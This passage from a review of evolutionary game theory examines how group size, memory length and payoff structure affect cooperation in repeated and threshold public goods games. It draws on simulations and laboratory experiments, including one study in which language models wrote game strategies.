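When the benefit b is 1.5 and c is 1, one round of memory is enough in pairs, and two rounds are enough in groups of any size. When b is 1.1, pairs need five rounds, groups of ten need nine, and no group needs more than ten rounds. Longer memory can therefore make up for low benefits, and large groups need only a few more rounds than pairs.

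A longer memory does much less to help cooperation get started. When all-or-none players look back k rounds, the right side of the condition for x^(n − 1) is divided by k, because they try to cooperate with defectors less often. In groups of ten with b at 1.5, they need a share of 98 per cent when k is 2 and still need 82 per cent when k is 10. The exponent n − 1 weakens the effect of memory just as it weakened the effect of longer games on strict players. A longer memory also lengthens the pause in cooperation after every accident.

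Hilbe and colleagues derived these rules from three requirements: players should keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, recover from mistakes within k rounds, and respond to a defection by defecting for k rounds. To check how much their choice of requirements mattered, they tested all 65,536 deterministic two-player strategies with two rounds of memory. With errors in 1 per cent of moves, only 11 strategies were both cooperative and stable. Eight of these were equivalent to all-or-none rules with one or two rounds of memory, and the other three were versions that responded a round late. Another 15 stable strategies led to mutual defection.

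Similar rules evolved in simulations where mutants could use any probabilities and cooperating benefited only the partner. In populations of 100 with an error rate of 0.1 per cent and rare mutations, pairs that remembered two rounds cooperated much more once the partner's benefit exceeded 1.5 times the cost, while pairs that remembered one round did so only once it exceeded twice the cost. In the linear game, where a cooperator in a pair gets back half the benefit b, these thresholds correspond to b = 1.2c and b = 1.33c. Hauert and Schuster had also seen strategies resembling the two-round rule evolve in pairs.

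Longer memory did little to raise cooperation when players knew how often each of them had cooperated in the last few rounds but not in which rounds. Hilbe and colleagues concluded that memory helps players coordinate as well as judge one another. All-or-none players all make the same move unless someone errs, and they can do this only if they remember the same sequence of events.

### Fixing a relation between payoffs

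In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in an endless two-person game can fix a linear relation between its own payoff and the other player's, whatever the other player does. Later work found that the same is possible in groups. A zero-determinant strategy, named after a step in the mathematics, enforces

π_others = s · π_own + (1 − s) · l,

where π_own is the player's average payoff per round and π_others is the average for the rest of the group. The slope s determines how closely the two payoffs move together. If everyone uses the same strategy, everyone earns the baseline payoff l.

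Proportional tit for tat has a slope of 1. It cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the other members who cooperated last time, and always earns the group average. An extortionate strategy has a baseline l of zero and a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of 0.8, the others earn on average 80 per cent of what the extortioner earns. A generous strategy also has a slope between 0 and 1, but its baseline is the payoff from full cooperation, b − c. A generous player never earns more than the group average and bears a larger share of the loss when someone defects.

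It takes little algebra to see why generosity fails in large groups. Suppose n − 1 generous players meet one mutant. Let g be how far each generous player's payoff falls below b − c, and d how far the mutant's rises above it. For a generous player, the rest of the group consists of n − 2 generous players and the mutant, so the enforced relation becomes

d − (n − 2)g = −(n − 1)sg, or d = g[(n − 2) − (n − 1)s].

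Since nobody can raise the group's total above that of full cooperation, g is never negative. The mutant therefore gains only if s is less than 1 − 1/(n − 1). With a slope of 0.8, generous players resist defectors in groups of up to six. In the meadow, a defector among three generous players averages 5.1 hours a year, less than the 7 each would get from full cooperation. In a group of eight with the same b and c, a defector averages 8.1 hours and can invade.

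To keep defectors out, the slope must be at least 0.89 in groups of ten and 0.99 in groups of a hundred, so players in large groups can be only slightly generous.

In 2015 Hilbe and colleagues simulated a population of 100 in which players could use a generous strategy, an extortionate strategy or proportional tit for tat, or could always cooperate or always defect. The benefit b was twice c, players made no accidental moves, and one update in a thousand was a mutation. Generous players were the most common type in groups of fewer than six, while defectors and extortioners did best in larger groups.

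Generous players could not invade a population of defectors directly, even in small groups. Extortioners and proportional tit for tat players could enter by drift, because a single one among defectors earns the same as they do. Once these two types were common enough, generous players could replace them. In groups of eight, the population remained one of defectors or extortioners.

The five strategies leave out the all-or-none rule. A zero-determinant player's chance of cooperating must change in equal steps as more of the others cooperate, so the player cannot treat unanimity as a special case. Hilbe and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with every strategy that remembers one round, assuming rare mutations and setting b at 2.4c. Average payoffs were close to the maximum in small groups and fell sharply in larger ones. Selection favoured the all-or-none rule at every group size they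 tried, but the share of time the population spent near it fell from more than 20 per cent in groups smaller than five to 12 per cent in groups of seven.

In another simulation, one player kept a fixed strategy while the other group members adapted to it. In small groups, a fixed player with a reciprocal strategy moved the others towards cooperation. In groups of eight, the fixed player's strategy had little effect on the strategies the others adopted, except that an unconditional cooperator still encouraged defection.

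### Group size, memory and population size

In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) measured what share of possible strategies is robust, because the existence of a stable cooperative strategy does not tell us how often evolution will find one. They called a cooperative strategy robust if selection favours no mutant that appears in a population of N players using it. Their calculations covered infinitely repeated games with any group size and any memory length.

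For zero-determinant players, one can find the condition by extending the calculation above. A resident shares a group with the only mutant in a fraction (n − 1)/(N − 1) of its games, and loses g in each of them. The mutant's payoff must be no higher than the resident's average, which requires

s ≥ 1 − 1/(n − 1) + 1/(N − 1).

The lowest slopes that meet this condition are:

| Group size | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
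|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.99 |

When the whole population forms one group, the slope must be exactly 1. This agrees with Stewart and Plotkin's more general result that only strategies like tit for tat are then robust. Mistakes disrupt cooperation between these strategies. When the population is larger than the group, some robust cooperative strategies always exist, but they must respond strongly enough to rare defections. *Small games and long memories promote cooperation* (2014), an earlier version of the work, stated that a large enough population guarantees such strategies for any group size.

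As groups grow, however, a smaller share of cooperative strategies is robust and a larger share of defecting strategies is. Populations drift out of both cooperation and defection, so they spend more time defecting when groups are large. Stable all-or-none rules still exist for groups of any size, but they may make up too small a share of possible strategies for random mutation to produce them often.

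Longer memory has the opposite effect because it lets players respond more effectively when someone occasionally deviates from what everyone else does. This helps cooperators more than defectors, who can do little more to punish a rare cooperator because they already defect. The share of cooperative strategies that are robust therefore grows relative to the share of defecting strategies that are robust. The effect weakens as the group approaches the size of the population.

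Stewart and Plotkin also let memory evolve, in populations of ten with b = 1.2c and rare mutations. When players interacted in pairs, memories became longer, cooperators became more common than defectors, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten players formed a single group, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defection remained more common. This contrast exaggerates the effect of group size, because robust cooperation nearly disappears only when the group is the whole population. Cooperation would do better in a group of ten within a population of thousands.

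### What the simulations held constant

Pinheiro and colleagues found cooperation over a wide range of group sizes, while Hilbe and colleagues and Stewart and Plotkin found that it declined. Their assumptions differed in several ways:

| Study | Strategies | Group sizes | Accidental moves | Mutation | Held constant as groups grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinheiro and colleagues | all fixed replies to the number of cooperators | 2 to 10 | 5% | rare | b/n |
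| Hilbe and colleagues, 2015 | five zero-determinant strategies | mainly 4 and 8 | none added | 0.1% | b |
| Hilbe and colleagues, 2015 | all strategies with one round of memory | up to at least 7 | none added | rare | b |
| Stewart and Plotkin | all strategies with a given memory | 2 to 10 | none added | rare | b |

The last column probably explains much of the disagreement. Pinheiro and colleagues set b/n at 0.85c, so contributors got back 85 per cent of the cost of their own contribution whatever the group size, and b reached 8.5c in groups of ten. With these payoffs, in an endless game without mistakes, all-or-none players can spread once they make up 46 per cent of the population in groups of five and 65 per cent in groups of ten. With b fixed at 2.4c, as in the 2015 simulations, they need 78 and 93 per cent. The share they need rises with group size even when b grows in proportion to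 the group.

The mutants also differed. Pinheiro and colleagues considered only fixed replies, so an exact all-or-none rule was one of a few thousand possible strategies. When each reply is a random probability, a mutant rarely comes close to such a rule, and the chance is even lower in larger groups because a strategy must specify more replies.

### When more kinds of response undermine cooperation

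In *Super-additive cooperation* (2024), Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion about players who respond by degrees. Their players met in pairs, so this was not an n-person game. Each population had 40 groups of 24 people. Players chose partners at random within their group, and 8 or 16 members of each group migrated every generation. Partners took turns giving each other any part of an endowment, and the receiver got twice the amount given. Most pairs interacted 100 times.

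A strategy consisted of an opening gift and a rule for answering the partner's last gift. In the simplest version, players could match the gift, give more, or give less. Cooperative reciprocity then spread and lasted under a wide range of conditions.

It no longer lasted when the researchers allowed what they call ambiguous reciprocity, in which players answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. Suppose a player who receives nothing gives 30 per cent of the endowment, one who receives a full endowment gives 70 per cent, and the response rises evenly in between. Two such players end up each giving half their endowment, whatever they gave at first.

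Escalating players still invaded, and soon nearly everyone gave the full amount. Since nobody could give more, the strength of escalation then hardly mattered, and it drifted until ambiguous players could invade. De-escalating players then replaced them. Ambiguous reciprocity was therefore only a temporary stage, and it would probably be rare in a population where it had destroyed cooperation.

Increasing the number of interactions to 1,000 made almost no difference, and quadrupling gifts instead of doubling them left cooperation very low. Allowing mistakes did not help either, although mistakes can stabilise all-or-nothing reciprocity. Cooperation often lasted when groups also competed and those with more resources tended to win. In many of these cases, neither competition nor repeated interaction was enough on its own to sustain cooperation.

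Efferson and colleagues argue that excluding ambiguous strategies has no biological justification, because small mutations of ordinary escalating or de-escalating strategies produce them. This is a strong objection to any model of graded reciprocity in which everyone uses the same simple response. Takezawa and Price found a wide basin of attraction, meaning that selection favours graded reciprocators over unconditional defectors from many starting points, but this does not establish that the reciprocators would also survive mutants that respond in other ways.

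More options do not always harm cooperation, though. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) also studied pairs, but his players could only cooperate or defect. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the 16 nearly deterministic strategies with one round of memory did not reach the maximum payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the 65,536 with two rounds reached it in every game he tried. Efferson and colleagues' populations had 960 members, so total population size alone does not explain why their results differed from his. However, their populations were divided into small groups and their players could change how much they gave, which left more room for drift among strategies that behaved almost identically.

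### Reputation and the choice of partners

Some strategies use information about individuals instead of the group's total. In *Effects of group size and memory on the evolution of cooperation*, Cox, Sluckin and Steele (1999) found that cooperation could become dominant and stable in very large groups if players remembered several past rounds and could refuse to play with certain others. Each player had only a limited number of interactions per round. Refusing to play affects only the player refused, but keeping track of individuals takes more memory.

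*Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) models integrated reciprocators, who help others after receiving help themselves and also consider reputation when choosing whom to help. Each group meets only once, so players cannot respond to its earlier behaviour. Under the replicator equation, integrated reciprocators can coexist with defectors, and a modest payoff penalty for using the more complicated strategy can stabilise the mixture. The reciprocators' share of the mixture still declines as groups grow.

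## 2016 to 2025: What changes in the payoffs as groups grow, and what experiments show

If ten people share a deer instead of five, each gets half as much meat, but a flood warning heard by ten people instead of five helps each of them just as much and doubles the total benefit. The claim that larger groups cooperate less is therefore incomplete without specifying how the payoffs change as people join. Many experiments with people have produced conflicting results for this reason, as did some of the simulations.

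### Three ways to enlarge the same game

Suppose cooperating costs the cooperator c = 1 and produces a benefit b = 1.5, which is split equally among all group members, including the cooperator. In a pair, the cooperator gets back 0.75, for a net loss of 0.25, and its partner gains 0.75. If the group grows to ten and b and c stay the same, the cooperator gets back only 0.15, for a net loss of 0.85, and each of the other nine members gains 0.15.

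If the total benefit b stays at 1.5, as with the deer, each member receives only 0.15 from an act of cooperation. The cooperator loses 0.85, and full cooperation is still worth 0.5 to each member. If the benefit per member, b/n, stays at 0.75, as with the flood warning, the cooperator still loses only 0.25, but b rises to 7.5 and full cooperation is worth 6.5 to each member. If P stays at 1/3, its value in the pair, b rises to 2.5.

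The next table gives the share of the population that strict players need in order to spread, in games that last 100 rounds on average:

| Group size | b fixed at 1.5 | P fixed at 1/3 | b/n fixed at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 27% | 17% |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 42% |

The share rises in every column, but how fast it rises depends on the payoffs.

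Whether a larger group makes it harder or easier to keep defectors out depends on which quantity stays fixed as the group grows. In a pair, strict players can keep defectors out if games last more than 1.5 rounds on average. In a group of ten, the threshold is 2.7 rounds if b is fixed, 1.5 if P is fixed, and only 1.04 if b/n is fixed. With a good like the flood warning, a larger group makes cooperation harder to start but easier to maintain.

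All these examples are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but changing the group size can end the dilemma. If b stays at 7.5, groups of seven or fewer have no dilemma, because every cooperator gets back more than it spends. If b/n stays at 0.3, groups of three or fewer have no dilemma either, because an act that costs 1 produces at most 0.9 for the whole group. Growth can also end the dilemma if crowding pushes the total benefit of an act below its cost.

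### Returns that rise and then fall

Real goods need not follow any of these patterns. *When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016) reviewed how group size affects three things that can make helping worthwhile: the helper's share of the benefit, its partners' response, and its relatedness to them.

When b is fixed, the helper's share falls as 1/n, but Powers and Lehmann doubt that returns in nature are ever this constant. A second sentry is unlikely to double a group's chance of spotting a predator. Yeast cells can break down sugar for one another, but their growth rate rises with the 0.15th power of the glucose available, so doubling the glucose makes them grow only 11 per cent faster. With such diminishing returns, the helper's share falls faster than 1/n.

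Other tasks need several helpers before they achieve much. Bark beetles must attack a conifer in large numbers to overcome its resin, and a few more beetles make little difference once they have succeeded. Suppose that groups of one to six people, all working, produce the following output and share it equally:

| Group size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 17 | 18 |
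| Output added by the last worker | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| That worker's own share of the addition | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The return to working is highest in groups of three. If a worker gives up 1.4 units, people in groups of two or three gain by working as long as their partners do, even without reciprocity. In groups of four or more, each person would rather leave the work to the others. Work is still hard to start in a group of three, because someone working alone would get back only a third of a unit.

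In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024), cooperation rose, fell and then rose again as groups grew. Contributions in this model reinforced one another, and the largest groups could include more cooperators.

Partners tend to respond less to any one player's actions in larger groups. In a repeated public goods game, players can react only to what the others do in total, so Powers and Lehmann estimate that one player's influence on the rest shrinks roughly as 1/n. Strict players are an exception, since they all stop cooperating after a single defection. Pairwise reciprocity, in which players respond to each partner separately, avoids this dilution but requires them to remember more. When people in one experiment had to recall whether each of 15 partners had cooperated last time, they were wrong 24 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had remembered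 half the partners and guessed the rest.

Relatedness also falls roughly as 1/n if the number of breeding members grows with the group. It can stay high in a huge insect colony because only one or a few queens breed.

Powers and Lehmann mainly object that many models hold constant something that would change in a larger group. In some models of punishment, members contribute to a common fund, and each defector receives the full punishment it provides, however many defectors there are. If ten defectors shared that punishment, each would receive only a tenth as much. Models of reputation often assume a fixed chance of knowing how a partner has behaved, whatever the group's size. But in simulations where only ten members saw each act, helping was stable in groups of 20 and very rare in groups of 100.

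### Goods that need a minimum number of contributors

Some goods require a certain number of contributors and gain nothing from more, such as a dam that takes three people to build. As on the shared pasture, a decisive contributor gains by helping, so this is not an n-person Prisoner's Dilemma. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, studied such games in random groups that play once. Every member receives 1 if at least k of the n members contribute, and contributing costs a fraction c of that benefit.

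A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the other members contribute. When a share p of the population contributes, contributing is therefore worthwhile if

C(n − 1, k − 1) p^(k − 1) (1 − p)^(n − k) > c.

If one contributor is enough, selection leads to a population in which a share 1 − c^(1/(n − 1)) contributes. With c at 0.4, that is 60 per cent in pairs and 10 per cent in groups of ten. Groups of ten also fail more often than pairs, because the chance that nobody contributes is 36 per cent rather than 16 per cent. If everyone has to contribute, contributors take over only when their share starts above c^(1/(n − 1)), which is 40 per cent in pairs and 90 per cent in groups of ten.

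De Jaegher's more surprising result is that cooperation can become possible when the task needs more contributors, for example nine in a group of ten instead of five. If the group needs five, a player's chance of being decisive never exceeds 26 per cent, whatever share of the population contributes. If it needs two or nine, the chance can reach 39 per cent. With c at 0.35, contributors can therefore persist when the group needs one, two, nine or ten of them, but not when it needs three to eight.

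But a high requirement helps only if most people already cooperate. When nine of the ten must contribute, contributors spread only if their share starts above 83 per cent, and it then settles at 93 per cent. When two are enough, their share needs to start above only 7 per cent, and it settles at 17 per cent. Strict and tolerant strategies in the repeated game differ in much the same way.

The effect of group size depends on whether larger groups need more contributors. If two are always enough, contributors can persist at a cost of up to 44 per cent of the benefit in groups of four and 39 per cent in groups of ten, so group size matters little. If half the group must contribute, the limit falls from 44 per cent in groups of four to 26 per cent in groups of ten and 18 per cent in groups of twenty.

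### Experiments in which larger groups gave more

Laboratory results seem contradictory at first. In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) noted that after half a century of research, scholars still disagreed about whether cooperation gets harder in larger groups, gets easier, or peaks at intermediate sizes.

Most public goods experiments hold the return per member fixed as the group grows, as in the flood warning example. *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013) reviewed six earlier studies of this kind and found that people cooperated moderately more in larger groups, mainly when the return was low. In a 1994 experiment by Mark Isaac and colleagues, each token that a player contributed returned 0.3 tokens to every member. People gave 18 per cent of their tokens in groups of four, 26 per cent in groups of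 ten and 44 per cent in groups of forty. When the return was 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

Nosenzo and colleagues then ran an experiment with 364 students in Nottingham, who stayed in the same group for ten rounds. With a return of 0.3, groups of four contributed 11 per cent of their tokens and groups of eight contributed 23 per cent. The larger groups already contributed more in the first round, 52 per cent compared with 40 per cent.

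Concern for other people, unlike reciprocity, might explain that early lead. Contributing a token left a player 0.7 tokens worse off at either group size, but it gave the other members a total of 0.9 tokens in a group of four and 2.1 in a group of eight. Someone who cares a little about the others therefore has a much better reason to contribute in the larger group.

With a return of 0.75, the same experiment showed the opposite effect. Average contributions were highest in pairs and lowest in groups of eight, even though the larger groups had far more to gain. At this return, b grows from 1.5 in pairs to 6 in groups of eight, as in the last column of the table of strict players' shares. First-round contributions were between 71 and 77 per cent in groups of two, three, four and eight. They then held fairly steady in pairs until the last round, but declined in the other groups, fastest in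 the groups of eight.

Nosenzo and colleagues concluded that a larger total benefit encourages people to contribute, but that cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. When almost everyone contributes at the start, the larger benefit can't raise contributions much, so the second effect dominates.

A 1976 experiment supports this explanation. Phillip Bonacich and colleagues compared groups of three, six and nine. Larger groups cooperated less when the cooperator's loss and the gain to the group both stayed constant, but more when the gain to the group rose with its size.

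### Holding the key payoffs constant

Martínez-Martínez and Normann compared groups of two, three, four, six and nine in a repeated game. They kept the payoffs for full cooperation, universal defection, lone cooperation and lone defection the same across group sizes.

In the basic version, these outcomes paid 14, 10, 6 and 18 points, so P was 1/2 and T was 3/2 at every group size. Cooperating always lowered a player's own payoff by 4 points and gave the others 8 in total. In a pair, the partner received all 8, while in a group of nine each of the eight partners received 1. Players who cared about other people's total earnings therefore had no extra reason to cooperate in larger groups. If all players were strict, the continuation probability needed to make cooperation worthwhile was also the same at every group size.

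The researchers ran the experiment in Düsseldorf in 2019 with 142 people, who each played 21 games. They formed new groups for every game, so the same person might play in a pair and then in a group of nine. Games ended at random times, after a minute on average. Players could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment, and they saw what proportion of the group was cooperating but not who.

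Cooperation averaged 57.2 per cent in pairs and fell steadily with group size to 13.2 per cent in groups of nine. Groups of two and three often reached full cooperation, but larger groups hardly ever did, and they lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, or players not knowing whether their partners will cooperate. To measure it, they imagine someone choosing between the strict strategy and permanent defection who believes that each partner is strict with probability p. The condition for choosing the strict strategy is Joshi's equation for the threshold frequency, except that p is a belief about one's partners instead of a share of the population.

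The next table gives the belief needed in the basic version of the experiment. It also gives the average number of rounds a game would have to last for the strict strategy to be the better choice when p is 50 per cent:

| Group size | Belief needed in the experiment | Rounds needed if p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 3 |
| 3 | 4% | 5 |
| 4 | 12% | 9 |
| 6 | 28% | 33 |
| 9 | 45% | 257 |

The design rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that larger groups made defection more tempting. In players' first choices, before anyone had seen a defection, cooperation was already about 4 percentage points lower for each extra group member. The decline was therefore not only a reaction to committed defectors, who are more likely to turn up in a larger group. Expectations probably played a part, although the researchers inferred them from behaviour rather than asking people.

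The exact beliefs in the table are less reliable because the calculation treats every tenth of a second as a new round, so an average game has 600 rounds. If people took a full second to react, the belief needed would be 26 per cent in groups of four and 60 per cent in groups of nine.

In other versions, the researchers doubled either the lone cooperator's loss or the lone defector's gain. Both changes reduced cooperation and weakened the effect of group size. Doubling the defector's gain left group size with no statistically significant effect, perhaps because even pairs cooperated too little for the rate to fall much further.

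In half the sessions, people could use a slider to choose any level of cooperation. Cooperation was much lower in these sessions than when people had only two choices, although Takezawa and Price's simulations of graded reciprocity suggest that the slider should help. Players could have started with small contributions and built up from there, but too few were willing to be the first to raise theirs.

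### Can a smaller temptation offset a larger group?

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, tested the same explanation by changing both group size and the gain from defecting. Their games had a three-in-four chance of continuing after each round, and players did well from cooperating only if all their partners cooperated too. Each player was paid $20 if everyone cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Defecting gained a player an extra $9 in some games and $1 in others, whatever the other players did.

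A group of four with a $1 gain requires the same belief as a pair with a $9 gain, if players think of their partners as independent of one another. The same is true of a group of ten with a $1 gain and a group of four with a $9 gain. The results come from the last five of 20 games:

| Group size | Gain from defecting | Belief needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
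| 2 | $9 | 33% | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $1 | 33% | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 4 | $9 | 69% | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 | $1 | 69% | 35.7% | 18.5% |

In later rounds, groups of four with the small temptation cooperated about as much as pairs with the large one. The required belief predicts first-round cooperation less well, because many more people cooperated when it risked only $1 than that belief alone would predict.

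The measure also predicts cooperation better within an experiment than across experiments. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's groups of four needed a belief of only 12 per cent but rarely reached full cooperation. Boczoń and colleagues' groups of four with the small temptation needed 33 per cent, yet in 58 per cent of cases a player saw all three partners cooperate in the first round.

Boczoń and colleagues also tried an easier task, in which only two of the four players had to cooperate for the group to succeed. People still cooperated less than they did in pairs where both had to cooperate. The four players had to work out, without talking, which two would cooperate and which would free ride.

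### Learning during a session is not evolution

In Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment, pairs cooperated 29 percentage points more in the last seven games than in the first seven, and groups of three cooperated 45 points more. Groups of four or more showed no such increase. The participants changed their own strategies through learning, not through evolution across generations, and they brought expectations and habits from ordinary life. Many were willing to cooperate from the start, so the experiment cannot show how a few reciprocators would fare among defectors.

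People can also change their behaviour far more quickly than selection can. Boczoń and colleagues reduced some groups from four players to two halfway through a session, keeping the gain from defecting at $9. First-round cooperation rose from 18 to 60 per cent in the next game. When they enlarged groups from two to four, first-round cooperation fell to 17 per cent over the following ten games.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated selection over many generations. They asked three language models to write strategies for 20-round games, requesting selfish strategies in some instructions and strategies that served the group in others. They then simulated a population of 512 users who copied the choice of model and instruction from users who earned more, with occasional mutations.

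In a simulated public goods game with b at 2 and c at 1, groups of four achieved 65 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation, while groups of 64 achieved 4 per cent. The share of users with group-minded strategies was 40 per cent in the small groups and 11 per cent in the large ones. Because b stayed fixed, a cooperator got back half its cost in a group of four and only 3 per cent in a group of 64, so the simulation doesn't separate the effect of more players from that of a lower return.

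### Talking and making rules

Talking should help if the problem is uncertainty about other people's intentions. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four exchange messages before each game in which defecting gained a player $9. First-round cooperation rose from less than 1 per cent to 95 per cent, and cooperation in later rounds reached 80 per cent. The effect disappeared when the researchers shortened the games to two rounds on average. Cooperation was then barely an equilibrium, so even players who trusted one another had almost no reason to keep their word.

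Powers and Lehmann expect large human groups to solve the problem by creating institutions, such as a common fund for punishing people who don't contribute. Earlier experiments had shown that people in small groups cooperate more when they can set up such institutions. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) tested whether larger groups would set them up too, and found that institutions almost never formed once groups grew from four people to eight or twelve.
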